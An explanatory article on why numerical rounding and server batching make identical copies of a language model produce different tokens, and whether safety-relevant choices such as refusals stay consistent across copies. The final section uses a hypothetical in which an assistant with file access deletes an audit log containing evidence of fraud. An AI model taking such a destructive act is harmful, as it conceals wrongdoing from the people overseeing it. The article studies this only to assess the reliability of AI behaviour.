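# Can numerical noise change what a language model decides?

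## Why do identical copies of a model compute slightly different numbers?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies run many copies of the same model at once. The copies share the same weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so in exact arithmetic they would compute the same values from the same input. In practice their values often differ, because computers round numbers and the order in which a machine adds them affects the rounding. Numerical noise is the part of the difference that comes only from this rounding, with the model and the input unchanged.

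The differences are tiny, but the model produces a single token at each step, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one it produces. That token then becomes part of the input for every later step. If one copy of a model refuses a dangerous request or misuses a tool, people responsible for safety will want to know whether the other copies do the same.

### From scores to tokens

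At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the text so far is "The museum opens at" and the model has only three tokens to choose from.

| Token | Logit | e to that power | Probability |
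|---|---|---|---|
| nine | 2.0 | 7.39 | 66.5% |
| ten | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24.5% |
| noon | 0.0 | 1.00 | 9.0% |

The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, measured in nats. A margin of g nats makes the top token e^g times as probable as the second. Here the margin is 1 nat, so "nine" is 2.72 times as probable as "ten".

Greedy decoding, also known as temperature 0, always takes the token with the highest logit, so it would give "nine" every time. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities and would give "ten" in about a quarter of runs. Greedy decoding would be fully repeatable in exact arithmetic, and many people treat it as such, but a small numerical error can change its choice when the top two logits are close. If they had been 2.00 and 1.99, an error of 0.02 in one of them could have made "ten" the highest.

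### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a limited number of significant digits (the mantissa) and an exponent that sets the scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates the resulting rounding with decimal numbers limited to three significant digits. In that format, 1230 + 23.4 becomes 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, needs five digits.

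When each addition is rounded, the order of the additions affects the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run models. The next number BF16 can hold after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1.0 gives 1.0078. If 1.0 comes first, each small number is lost to rounding as it is added, and the total is 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give about 1.0043.

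| Format | Bits | Mantissa bits | Next number after 1 | 1.00012 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 1.0078 | 1 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 1.00098 | 1 |
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 1.00000012 | 1.00012004 |

BF16 and FP16 have the same total length, but BF16 uses more of its bits for the exponent, which gives it a wider range but fewer digits of precision. FP32 reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Yuan and colleagues also show that adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders gives slightly different totals even in FP32.

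*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the three formats on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. The smallest observed change in the model's margins was 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These are exactly the ratios expected from the mantissa lengths (2³ and 2¹³). The typical change was only about 870 times as large in FP16 as in FP32, because FP32 is fine enough for accumulated errors to show up.

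However, 16-bit multiplication doesn't usually round to 16 bits at every step. According to *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a page in the manual of the machine-learning library PyTorch, such operations typically keep their running totals in FP32. The rounding to 16 bits then comes at the end, so two slightly different totals usually round to the same 16-bit number. Occasionally they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and round to different numbers. This fits another of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's measurements, which found that about half of the margins in each 16-bit format did not change at all.

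### What changes the order

Most of the work in running a model is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a sum of many products, often thousands. GPUs, the chips that do this work, have many cores running in parallel. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and kernels for the same operation may group the additions differently. One core can add up a whole sum, or several cores can each add up a piece and then combine the pieces.

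The fastest grouping depends on how much other work the server has. Servers rarely process a request alone. *LLM-42* (2026) describes dynamic batching, in which a server runs together whatever requests are waiting, as a standard technique. The same request may therefore run with two others at one moment and sixty at another. In a large batch, every core has its own sum to compute, but in a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores. Splitting a sum changes how its numbers are grouped for addition, but not the numbers themselves.

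*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces several such routes in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source engines for serving models. One kernel for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, splits its work into a number of pieces that depends on the batch. When a model is spread over several GPUs, the method for adding up their partial results depends on how many bytes they send for the batch. How the engine processes the request itself also matters. If it reads 100 tokens at once and then generates 50 more, it groups the sums differently than if it reads all 150 at once.

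Hardware is another source of differences, because GPUs vary in core count and built-in instructions, and the best grouping on one may not be the best on another. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Library*, the manual for its matrix routines, guarantees bit-identical results from run to run only within one software version and on GPUs with the same architecture and number of core clusters. Yuan and colleagues tested twelve set-ups, covering two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, and found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two.

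Findings differ on whether larger batches cause more variation. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found more with large ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. They used different measures, so the results may not conflict, but they give no basis for assuming that a particular batch size is safe.

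### Server load or thread timing?

A common explanation for these differences, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that thousands of GPU threads run at once and add their numbers in the order they finish, which varies by chance from run to run. This mechanism does exist. An NVIDIA post on its CUB library describes a fast mode in which threads add to a shared total in no fixed order, and repeated runs give slightly different sums.

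Thinking Machines Lab argues that thread timing does not cause the differences when a language model runs. Kernels can avoid additions whose order depends on thread timing with little loss of speed, and the kernels in a typical forward pass (the computation that produces the logits for the next token) do avoid them. The lab multiplied the same two BF16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times after a first run, and every result matched the first one exactly. If thread timing were the cause, some results should have differed. NVIDIA's manual is consistent with this, except that the library may pick different internal methods when several streams of work run at the same time.

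A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return exactly the same results. But each user controls only their own request. Other users' traffic determines the load, which determines the batch size, which in turn determines the order in which numbers are added. The usual kernels lack batch invariance, the property that a request gets bit-identical results whatever other requests are processed with it.

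Later measurements support this. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the same sequences through Qwen2.5-0.5B twice alone and once in a batch of 32. Across 32,640 positions, the top token never differed between the solo runs, but batching changed it 62 times. Most of the models they tested were small. Xin and colleagues tested serving engines directly and changed only the load. With SGLang, the model's answer changed on 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

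This dependence on the batch isn't inherent to floating-point arithmetic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that an operation whose results varied with the batch on an NVIDIA GPU gave bit-identical results on an Apple chip. On the NVIDIA GPU, the variation also happened to disappear at certain text lengths. They call batch invariance "an implementation choice", at least for this kind of operation.

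### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They first diverged at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is a borough of New York City, so the two versions state the same fact, but the first is a little more precise.

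That split alone cannot explain 80 different texts. The 992 answers with Queens must have diverged again later, many times, since no single text accounts for more than 78 of them. The count doesn't show how much the 80 texts differed in substance, because a changed comma counts the same as a changed claim.

He and colleagues then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical. Because the weights, prompt and decoding rule stayed fixed, this is direct evidence that the variation came from numerical noise that depended on the batch.

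The fix slows the model down. For 1,000 short answers from the smaller Qwen3-8B, the default version of vLLM took 26 seconds and the faster of two batch-invariant versions took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for a deterministic mode in SGLang built on the same kernels. On larger models spread over several GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of the two engines took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times.

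*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout training and serving, with little overhead. But vLLM's page *Batch Invariance* says that operators have to turn batch invariance on, and Xin and colleagues found that neither engine is batch-invariant under standard settings. Even with batch-invariant kernels, a different GPU or software version can change the numbers.

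### Other reasons why copies differ

Two copies can also give different answers for reasons unrelated to rounding. The most familiar is random sampling, which in the museum example eventually produces all three tokens even with exact arithmetic. Using the same seed, the number that starts the random draws, makes the draws repeatable. Noise can still occasionally change the chosen token, because it can slightly shift the border between two tokens and a draw close to that border may then fall on the other side.

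The input may also differ, for example because the instructions include the date, the users have different files or a search result has changed since yesterday. The weights may differ too if the company has updated the model or quantized it, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same openly available model has performed differently at different providers, and lists prompt templates, quantization and serving software among the likely causes, along with numerical noise. A user who sees two different answers usually cannot tell which of these caused the difference.

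Experiments can isolate numerical noise by varying only the batch or the hardware, as in the Feynman test. Many studies of harmful behaviour vary something else, most often the random draws or the number format, so their results bear on numerical noise only indirectly. They can still help to show which choices noise can flip, and whether a response that has begun to differ ends in a different decision.

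## Which token choices can the noise change?

Under greedy decoding, numerical noise changes the text only when it changes which token scores highest. This depends on the margin between the top two tokens' scores and on how far the noise moves it. Researchers have measured both in the same unit, which makes it possible to estimate how often two copies of a model will choose different tokens.

### The condition for a flip

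Suppose one copy of a model gives its top token the logit a and a rival token the logit b. A second copy computes these logits as a + x and b + y, where x and y are small rounding differences. The rival gets the higher logit in the second copy only if y − x is larger than a − b, meaning the noise raises the rival relative to the top token by more than the original gap between them.

In the museum example, "nine" led "ten" by 1 nat. If noise subtracts 0.05 from "nine" and adds 0.05 to "ten", the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.9, and "nine" still has the higher logit. A tie would take ten times as much noise. If noise adds 0.05 to both logits, the gap doesn't change, and if it raises "nine" relative to "ten", the gap grows.

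The rival is usually the second-ranked token, but a third token can also overtake the leader if it is close enough and gains more from the noise. In *Vega-Fafnir*, a study from Intel, Khan and Kumar R (2026) use a version of the condition that covers this case. They run the same text through a model in two ways, look at the 16 highest-ranked tokens and find the one that gained most on the leader. If the margin is at least as large as that gain, none of these tokens can have overtaken the leader.

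### How wide the margins are

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured margins and noise on three open models with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions from four mathematics and science benchmarks on three types of NVIDIA GPU (A100, L40S and H100). The weights, software and maximum batch size stayed the same, and decoding was greedy. The researchers also had to fix the date that one model's prompt template inserts, because when a test ran past midnight, the new date alone could change the answers to over a third of the prompts. With the date fixed, the differences between GPU types are direct evidence about numerical noise.

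Across 2.6 million positions, the median margin was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model, so the top token was usually far ahead. But about 1% of positions were within 0.1 nats of a tie, and about 1 in 10,000 were within 0.001 nats.

To measure the noise, Cooper and colleagues compared the margin at the same position on two GPU types, up to the first divergence, because the two runs have different inputs after that. In BF16, the median shift in the margin was 0.063 nats.

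| Measurement | Nats | Top token's probability as a multiple of the second's |
|---|---|---|
| Median shift between GPU types, BF16 | 0.063 | 1.07 |
| Median margin at first divergence, BF16 | 0.125 | 1.13 |
| Median margin over all positions | 4 to 19 | 55 to about 180 million |

A shift of 0.063 nats can easily change the choice between two tokens at 51% and 49%, but not when one token is 55 times as probable as the next. The observed flips were consistent with the condition. The median margin at the first divergence was 0.125 nats, or a split of about 53% to 47% between the two leading tokens.

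Such positions are rare, but long answers contain many of them. For 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, the generated text differed between at least one pair of GPU types.

Runs on a single GPU type agreed much more often. Cooper and colleagues repeated each test with different seeds, which don't affect greedy decoding, so any differences came from how requests happened to share batches. In BF16, the margins were bit-identical at 95% to 99% of positions, and at most about a quarter of the paired answers diverged.

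Batching probably explains why this result differs from that of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, who found that about half of all margins changed. They compared a request running alone with the same request in a batch of 32. Cooper and colleagues kept the batch limit at 32 throughout, so their engine probably used the same kernels most of the time. Two copies on the same type of GPU under similar load should therefore agree more often than two copies on different hardware.

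### From near-ties to diverging answers

Cooper and colleagues combine the two measurements in a short formula. The chance p that noise flips a given token is

p = ½ × the expected chance that the margin is smaller than the shift.

The factor of one half is there because only a shift toward the rival token can cause a flip, and about half of shifts go that way. If each of L tokens independently has probability p of flipping, the chance that none flips is (1 − p)^L, so the chance that the answer diverges somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)^L.

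Margins close to zero are spread almost evenly, so the share of positions with a margin below a small value x is about ρx, where ρ is the density of near-ties. In the three models, ρ was between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat. With a density of 0.1 and a shift of 0.063 nats, 0.63% of positions have a margin smaller than the shift. Half of that gives a chance of divergence at each token of p ≈ 0.003. For a 300-token answer, (1 − p)^300 is about 0.39, so about 61% of such answers diverge.

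The same calculation gives the other values below. The FP32 column uses 0.000018 nats, the median shift between the A100 and the L40S in FP32.

| Length of answer in tokens | Answers that diverge, BF16 | Answers that diverge, FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9% | 0.003% |
| 300 | 61% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.9% |

These figures are rough. They use the median shift instead of the average the formula calls for, and a few large shifts could push the average above the median. The formula also assumes that the size of the shift is unrelated to the margin and that near-ties are equally common in every answer.

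When Cooper and colleagues tested the formula on 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5. The test supports the formula only as a guide to the order of magnitude. In the 12 combinations that used ordinary BF16, at least 31% of problems diverged, so the prediction could not overshoot by much. In each of the other six, only one to three problems diverged, too few to measure the rate precisely.

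The estimate may be too high because near-ties cluster. When some answers contain many near-ties and others few, fewer answers diverge than if the same number were spread evenly. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that shifts were about a quarter smaller where their model was most uncertain than where it was most certain, which would prevent some flips too.

Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, found a larger gap between prediction and measurement. Yashwanth multiplied random matrices on a GPU, running the same input once alone and once in a batch of 16, and treated the 1,024 outputs as logits. If the noise in each output were random and independent, the top output should have changed in 1.36% of the BF16 trials, or about 136 times in 10,000, but it never changed.

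Yashwanth's explanation is that the noise is correlated. If it moves the two leading outputs together, their difference stays the same and the choice doesn't flip. The evidence for this is weak, though it is possible in principle. The measure of correlation adds up estimates for about a million pairs of outputs, each with some sampling error. With 10,000 trials, independent noise of equal size would score about 89% from sampling error alone. The measured scores were 9% in BF16 and 47% in FP16.

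A simpler explanation is that most outputs probably didn't change at all, because the typical difference was at most about 0.1% of an output's size and the smallest possible step in BF16 is about 0.4%. The independent-noise model, by contrast, moves every output in every trial. A single multiplication also accumulates far less noise than the dozens of layers in a language model. The lack of flips in this simulation is therefore compatible with the many flips that Cooper and colleagues found in real models.

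### Why more precision doesn't end flips

If margins near zero are evenly spread, the number of flips is proportional to the noise, so a tenth of the noise causes a tenth of the flips. Reducing the noise further never stops flips entirely, because some positions will always be closer to a tie than the remaining noise.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's comparison of number formats fits this rule. Batching caused 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. BF16 had 8 times the noise of FP16 and about 7 times as many flips. The noise in FP32 was so much smaller that the rule predicts about 0.05 flips, so we would expect none in a test of this length.

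Larger tests do find flips in FP32. Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in FP32. It reduced the median shift between GPU types to 0.000018–0.000036 nats. At most 0.51% of problems still diverged, and in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark none did. Where flips remained, the median margin was 0.00001–0.00007 nats. LayerCast had made both the noise and the margins at which it could change a token thousands of times smaller.

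By the formula, a model running in FP32 on two GPU types would have to write about 770,000 tokens before a divergence became more likely than not. A single conversation is much shorter than that, but a company running thousands of copies of the model produces that much text quickly.

Flips stop only if the copies calculate exactly the same numbers. Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, comes close by fixing the order of additions in the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic. With it, only one problem in the evaluation diverged between GPU types. At one position, the H100 computed an exact tie, while on the other two GPUs one token led by 0.0000038 nats. The researchers traced the difference to an attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not control. All three GPUs still produced the same final answer.

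### Which positions are near-ties

To look more closely at where flips happen, Khan and Kumar R ran Qwen3-0.6B in BF16 on one GPU and generated up to 128 tokens for each of 150 prompts. They compared a reference run, which processed one token at a time, with three other ways of doing the same calculation: batching four prompts together, padding the prompt to a fixed length, and checking several guessed tokens at once to save time (speculative decoding).

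Each of these changed between 60% and 69% of the answers, while repeating the reference run on 60 prompts changed none. The three comparisons produced 296 first divergences, all at a margin of 0.375 nats or less and all but one at 0.25 or less. The median margin over all positions was much larger, at 3.12 nats.

The exact margins reflect how coarse BF16 is. Logits between 16 and 32 can only take values 0.125 apart in this format, so many tokens with slightly different scores are rounded to the same value. In 39% of the first divergences, the top two tokens were exactly tied in the reference run. The median margin was 0.125, or one step. Cooper and colleagues found the same median, as did Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty. For logits of this size, a near-tie in BF16 means a gap of zero, one or two steps.

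Near-ties are more common in some kinds of text than in others. GSM8K answers are mostly arithmetic. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions, which the model answered with an explanation. The last column below refers to speculative decoding.

| Questions | Positions with a margin of 0.25 nats or less | Answers that diverged |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.6% | 41% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 81% |
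| ARC-Challenge | 10.8% | 74% |

The science answers had about twice as many near-ties and diverged almost twice as often. Of the two ARC sets, the one with more near-ties diverged less often, but the sets contain only 43 and 34 prompts, so this may be chance.

A likely reason for the difference is that an explanation can continue in more acceptable ways than a sum can. In one answer about ecosystems, the reference run put a comma after "influence the environment" and the other run put "and". A flip rate measured on arithmetic may therefore underestimate the rate for ordinary prose.

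A given change in the arithmetic leaves the chosen token the same at most near-ties. In a separate set of 5,253 positions, 4.5% had a margin of 0.25 nats or less, but only 1.4% flipped in at least one of five comparisons. The margin still predicted flips very well. When Khan and Kumar R compared a position that flipped with one that didn't, the one that flipped had the smaller margin 99.3% of the time.

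A flip is also not necessarily an error, since at a near-tie neither run's token is clearly the correct one. The researchers compared both ways of running the model with the same model in FP32. The reference run chose a different token from FP32 at 34 of 5,380 positions, and speculative decoding did so at 24.

Training can change how many near-ties a model has, because they depend on its weights. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with an extra penalty whenever the margin fell below 1.5 nats. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, this produced 35% fewer flips (128 instead of 197) and reduced the share of diverging answers from 53.8% to 38.1%. It also reduced accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%.

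Training made near-ties rarer, but the noise could flip the remaining ones just as easily. The noise stayed the same size because it comes from the hardware and software, and the flips that still occurred had the same median margin as before, 0.125 nats. The benefit didn't carry over to programming problems, which were not part of the training.

An earlier version of the penalty made the problem worse. It raised the correct token relative to its strongest rival even where the model ranked the rival higher, which brought unlikely correct tokens almost level with the top-ranked token. The version that worked widened the lead of whichever token the model already ranked first. This matters for safety because a wide margin makes a choice repeatable even if the choice is bad.

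### Can noise overturn a clear lead?

So far the noise has been small compared with most margins. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* that language models can amplify rounding errors chaotically. If that produced large changes in the logits, noise could change the token choice even when the margin is wide.

Researchers made tiny changes to the numerical representation of a prompt in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and measured how much the model's final internal state, from which the logits are calculated, changed. Most of the changes had no effect because rounding removed them, but a few were amplified by a factor of more than a million. The model responded smoothly, as it would in exact arithmetic, only when the changes were much larger.

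But a very small change can still be small after it is multiplied by a million. In the main FP32 test, the final state never moved by more than about 0.015, and in three of the four combinations of model and dataset it moved by less than 0.0004. In those three, the average margin and the smallest margin were equal to four decimal places. For Llama on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, both were 0.6175 nats. In the fourth combination, the average was 0.535 nats and the smallest was 0.504.

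The flips in the study come from a different experiment, in which Islam and colleagues altered the numerical representation of the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were almost tied. They then varied the representation in tiny steps on a grid around that point, and the top token differed between neighbouring points about 16% of the time. This is good evidence that the top token in a near-tie can be very hard to predict, but it doesn't show that noise can reverse a clear lead.

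The study also attributes failure rates of 23% to 31% in systems of several cooperating models to numerical noise. It contains no experiment on such systems, so this is a conjecture.

Changes to the weights can produce much larger shifts. Compression changes the weights, so it isn't numerical noise, but it can stand in for noise of increasing size. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies.

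Felicio derived essentially the same formula as Cooper and colleagues, in which the flip rate is half the density of near-ties multiplied by the average shift. For each of five kinds of text, the typical measured rate was within 10% of the prediction. Where margins were small, the shift narrowed the margin in 50.4% of cases, which supports the factor of one half.

The formula fails when the shifts are large. Third-ranked tokens then overtake the top-ranked token more often than the formula allows. With weights stored in only 2 bits each, 94% to 100% of token choices changed.

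Khan and Kumar R simulated weights of different precision and checked how often the altered model chose the same token as the original. Their measurements show that a wide margin protects the choice less as precision falls. The right-hand column includes only positions where the altered model's own margin was at least 2 nats, meaning that its top token was at least 7.4 times as probable as the next.

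| Change to the model | Same token, all positions | Same token, margin of 2 nats or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding differences only | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| 8-bit weights | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| 6-bit weights | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| 4-bit weights | 80.9% | 95.7% |
| 3-bit weights | 21.6% | 54.6% |

Rounding alone changed none of the clear choices, but using 4-bit weights changed more than 4% of them. So if one provider serves a model in 16 bits and another serves it in 4, we can learn little about numerical noise from a difference in their answers.

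Felicio also proves a limit that holds for any kind of change. The top token can change only if the probability that moves from some tokens to others is at least half the difference between the top two. If one token has a probability of 90% and the next has 5%, at least 42.5 percentage points have to move, so rounding would have to alter the model's output drastically to change the top token.

### Models that choose between experts

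Mixture-of-experts models, a common design, could make large shifts more likely. Many of their layers contain separate subnetworks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and passes the token only to the highest-scoring ones. A dense model instead uses all of its weights for every token.

Noise can also change which expert the router selects if two experts have almost the same score and only one can be selected. The layer then uses different weights for that token, which may change its output by much more than rounding alone would. The condition for flipping a token stays the same, but the shift in the logits could be much larger than 0.063 nats.

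*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes this amplification as a source of instability in training. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) reports that the smallest rounding differences during training flipped near-tied choices between experts. The runs then diverged and produced models of equal quality that made mostly different routing decisions. A dense model with the same number of active weights was far more stable.

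During training, each numerical difference affects the next update to the weights, so small differences can build up over the run. A finished model's weights stay fixed during use. The training result shows that rounding can switch experts, but not how far one switch moves the logits.

*Variational Routing* (2026) tested a finished model, Granite-MoE-3B, by adding random noise separately at each layer. Even small amounts sharply reduced how often the router selected the same experts. The noise was artificial, so its effect may differ from that of rounding.

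*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the test closest to ordinary use, which counted how many different answers a model gave as the batch around its request changed. In repeated tests, the dense Qwen3-8B gave one answer and the dense Qwen3-14B gave two. Among the mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B also gave two, and gpt-oss-20b gave three or four. This suggests that some mixture-of-experts models may be more sensitive, but the models differed in size and family, and the prompts and software varied. The experiment didn't record which experts the router selected, so switched experts may not be the cause.

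In Felicio's compression tests on two mixture-of-experts models with 4-bit weights, switched experts accounted for 7% to 15% of the flips, while most came from other effects of compression. The share could be different for rounding, which disturbs both the router and the rest of the model much less than compression does.

In the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers from Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, agreed for the first 102 tokens, so switched experts don't make these models unstable at every step.

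A direct test would be to run the same text through one model at two batch sizes and record the selected experts and the logits. Comparing the logit shifts at positions where an expert changed to those at positions where none did would show how much a change of expert adds to the noise. For a choice with a margin of several nats, the largest shifts would matter more than the average.

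## Does a confident harmful choice stay the same in every copy?

Suppose an assistant with access to a company's files is writing a command about an audit log that contains evidence of fraud. The next word will be either "delete" or "keep". If one copy of the model deletes the log, will all the other copies delete it too?

Under greedy decoding, numerical noise can change a model's choice only when its top tokens are nearly tied. If the model strongly prefers one token, every copy that reads exactly the same text should choose that token, even if the choice is harmful.

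### Two cases

If the model gives "delete" a probability of 99% and "keep" 1%, the margin is the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6 nats. That is about 73 times the median shift of 0.063 nats that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPU types in BF16. A median shift toward "keep" would lower the probability of "delete" from 99% to 98.94%, and the copy would still delete the log.

If "delete" has a probability of 51% and "keep" has 49%, the margin is only 0.04 nats, smaller than the median shift. The same shift toward "keep" would lower "delete" from 51% to 49.4%, and the copy would keep the log. At least half of the shifts between GPU types are larger than 0.04 nats, and about half of those favour the rival token, so a copy on another GPU type would make the opposite choice at least a quarter of the time.

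Fu and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of probabilities. Because of the softmax function, a small change in the logits noticeably changes the probabilities when two tokens are about equally likely, but has much less effect on a probability close to 0% or 100%.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the rare, large shifts that the median doesn't reflect. For Qwen2.5-0.5B in BF16, only about 1 in 1,000 shifts caused by batching exceeded 0.375 nats. The table compares several margins with the median shift and with this 0.375-nat figure.

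| Probabilities of the top two tokens | Margin in nats | Multiple of the median shift (0.063) | Multiple of the 1-in-1,000 shift (0.375) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.20 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.41 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| 75% and 25% | 1.10 | 17 | 2.9 |
| 90% and 10% | 2.20 | 35 | 5.9 |
| 99% and 1% | 4.60 | 73 | 12 |

A choice can therefore be repeatable at a probability below 99%. At 75% against 25%, the margin is still almost three times the 1-in-1,000 shift. These multiples are only a rough guide, because the two shifts come from different models and set-ups. Both shifts also come from dense models, and shifts in mixture-of-experts models could be larger.

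In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's FP16 test, all 62 flips occurred where the margin was below 0.05 nats. Positions with margins that small made up 4.3% of the total, and even there, more than 95% of the choices stayed the same. None of the 8,166 positions with a margin of 2 nats or more flipped.

All of this assumes greedy decoding. With random sampling, about 1 copy in 100 would write "keep" even at 99% against 1%.

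### One act can have several wordings

Greedy decoding compares tokens, but safety depends on the action, and different tokens can lead to the same action. If a model deciding what to do with a log gives "delete" a probability of 50%, "erase" 49% and "keep" 1%, the margin between the top two tokens is only 0.02 nats, so noise can easily change the word. The model still removes the log either way, because "keep" is almost 4 nats behind "delete".

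The opposite can also happen, when a harmful act has several possible wordings and the harmless one has a single wording.

| Next token | What happens to the log | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| keep | It survives | 30% |
| delete | It is lost | 25% |
| erase | It is lost | 20% |
| wipe | It is lost | 15% |
| remove | It is lost | 10% |

Here the model would destroy the log in 70% of random samples, but greedy decoding chooses "keep". The margin between "keep" and "delete" is 0.18 nats, about three times the median shift, so most copies would keep the log and a few might delete it. So even when an act has a high total probability, greedy decoding may not choose it, and copies may disagree. The argument works only if one harmful token is far more probable than every token that leads to a different act.

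Real refusals show both patterns. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve a model's refusals when it samples at high temperatures, which make unlikely tokens more likely. They describe a model that has written "I" and whose top next token is "think", while "cannot", "can't" and "'m sorry" share much of the remaining probability. Greedy decoding would continue with "think", although the model might well have refused.

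One version of their method looks for such cases in the first few tokens. If the top token doesn't fit a known refusal but the wordings that do fit have a combined probability of at least 5%, the method chooses the most probable of those wordings. The researchers tried this version with Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests and 100 similar harmless ones.

The standard version already preserved all of the model's greedy refusals. The new version made the model refuse more often, including when it should have answered, and the share of prompts it handled correctly fell from about 89% to 84%. So for at least 1 prompt in 20, the model had a real chance of refusing even though another token ranked first.

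A near-tie may also occur between two wordings of a refusal. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful JailbreakBench requests under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". The next word was usually "cannot", "can't" or "don't". By then the model had already started to refuse, so a flip between "cannot" and "can't" would probably leave the decision unchanged.

The researchers recalculated the token rankings for 17 of these refusals. In two of them, the word the model had written at this point no longer ranked first. A near-tie would explain this, but so would the model's generation settings, which penalize repeated words.

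The first words of a response don't always show whether the model will refuse, either. Across the seven models in the study, 31 of 8,512 refusals under greedy decoding began as if the model would help, with words like "I can help you", and declined later, typically after about 22 tokens. So a response that flips from "I cannot" to "I can help" could still end in a refusal.

The models seem to have largely decided whether to refuse before they write anything. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Given one prompt that the model later refused and one that it didn't, the classifier ranked the refused prompt higher more than 99% of the time. This suggests that the decision depends on more than the choice of one word, though it doesn't prove that the state the classifier reads causes the refusal.

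### The margin applies to one context

The argument doesn't establish whether copies with different contexts will also delete the log, because a model might give "delete" a probability of 99% after one text and 40% after another. Contexts differ when copies receive different inputs or when their own earlier text has diverged. This seriously limits the argument for decisions that depend on a long stretch of earlier reasoning.

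Refusals are easier to test because they usually begin within the first few tokens, before the copies can diverge much. If the argument is right, changing the batch should affect only a few borderline refusals.

### Does batching change refusals?

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports four sets of experiments that tested this. Each compared the labels of a model's answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions, using greedy decoding. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a refusal) and questions that test for social bias. The capability prompts tested knowledge, scientific reasoning and common misconceptions. If noise affected answers regardless of their subject, the safety and capability labels should have changed about equally often.

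These experiments are mostly direct evidence about numerical noise, because the main comparisons changed only the batching. But the safety prompts include bias questions, so not every changed safety label involves a refusal.

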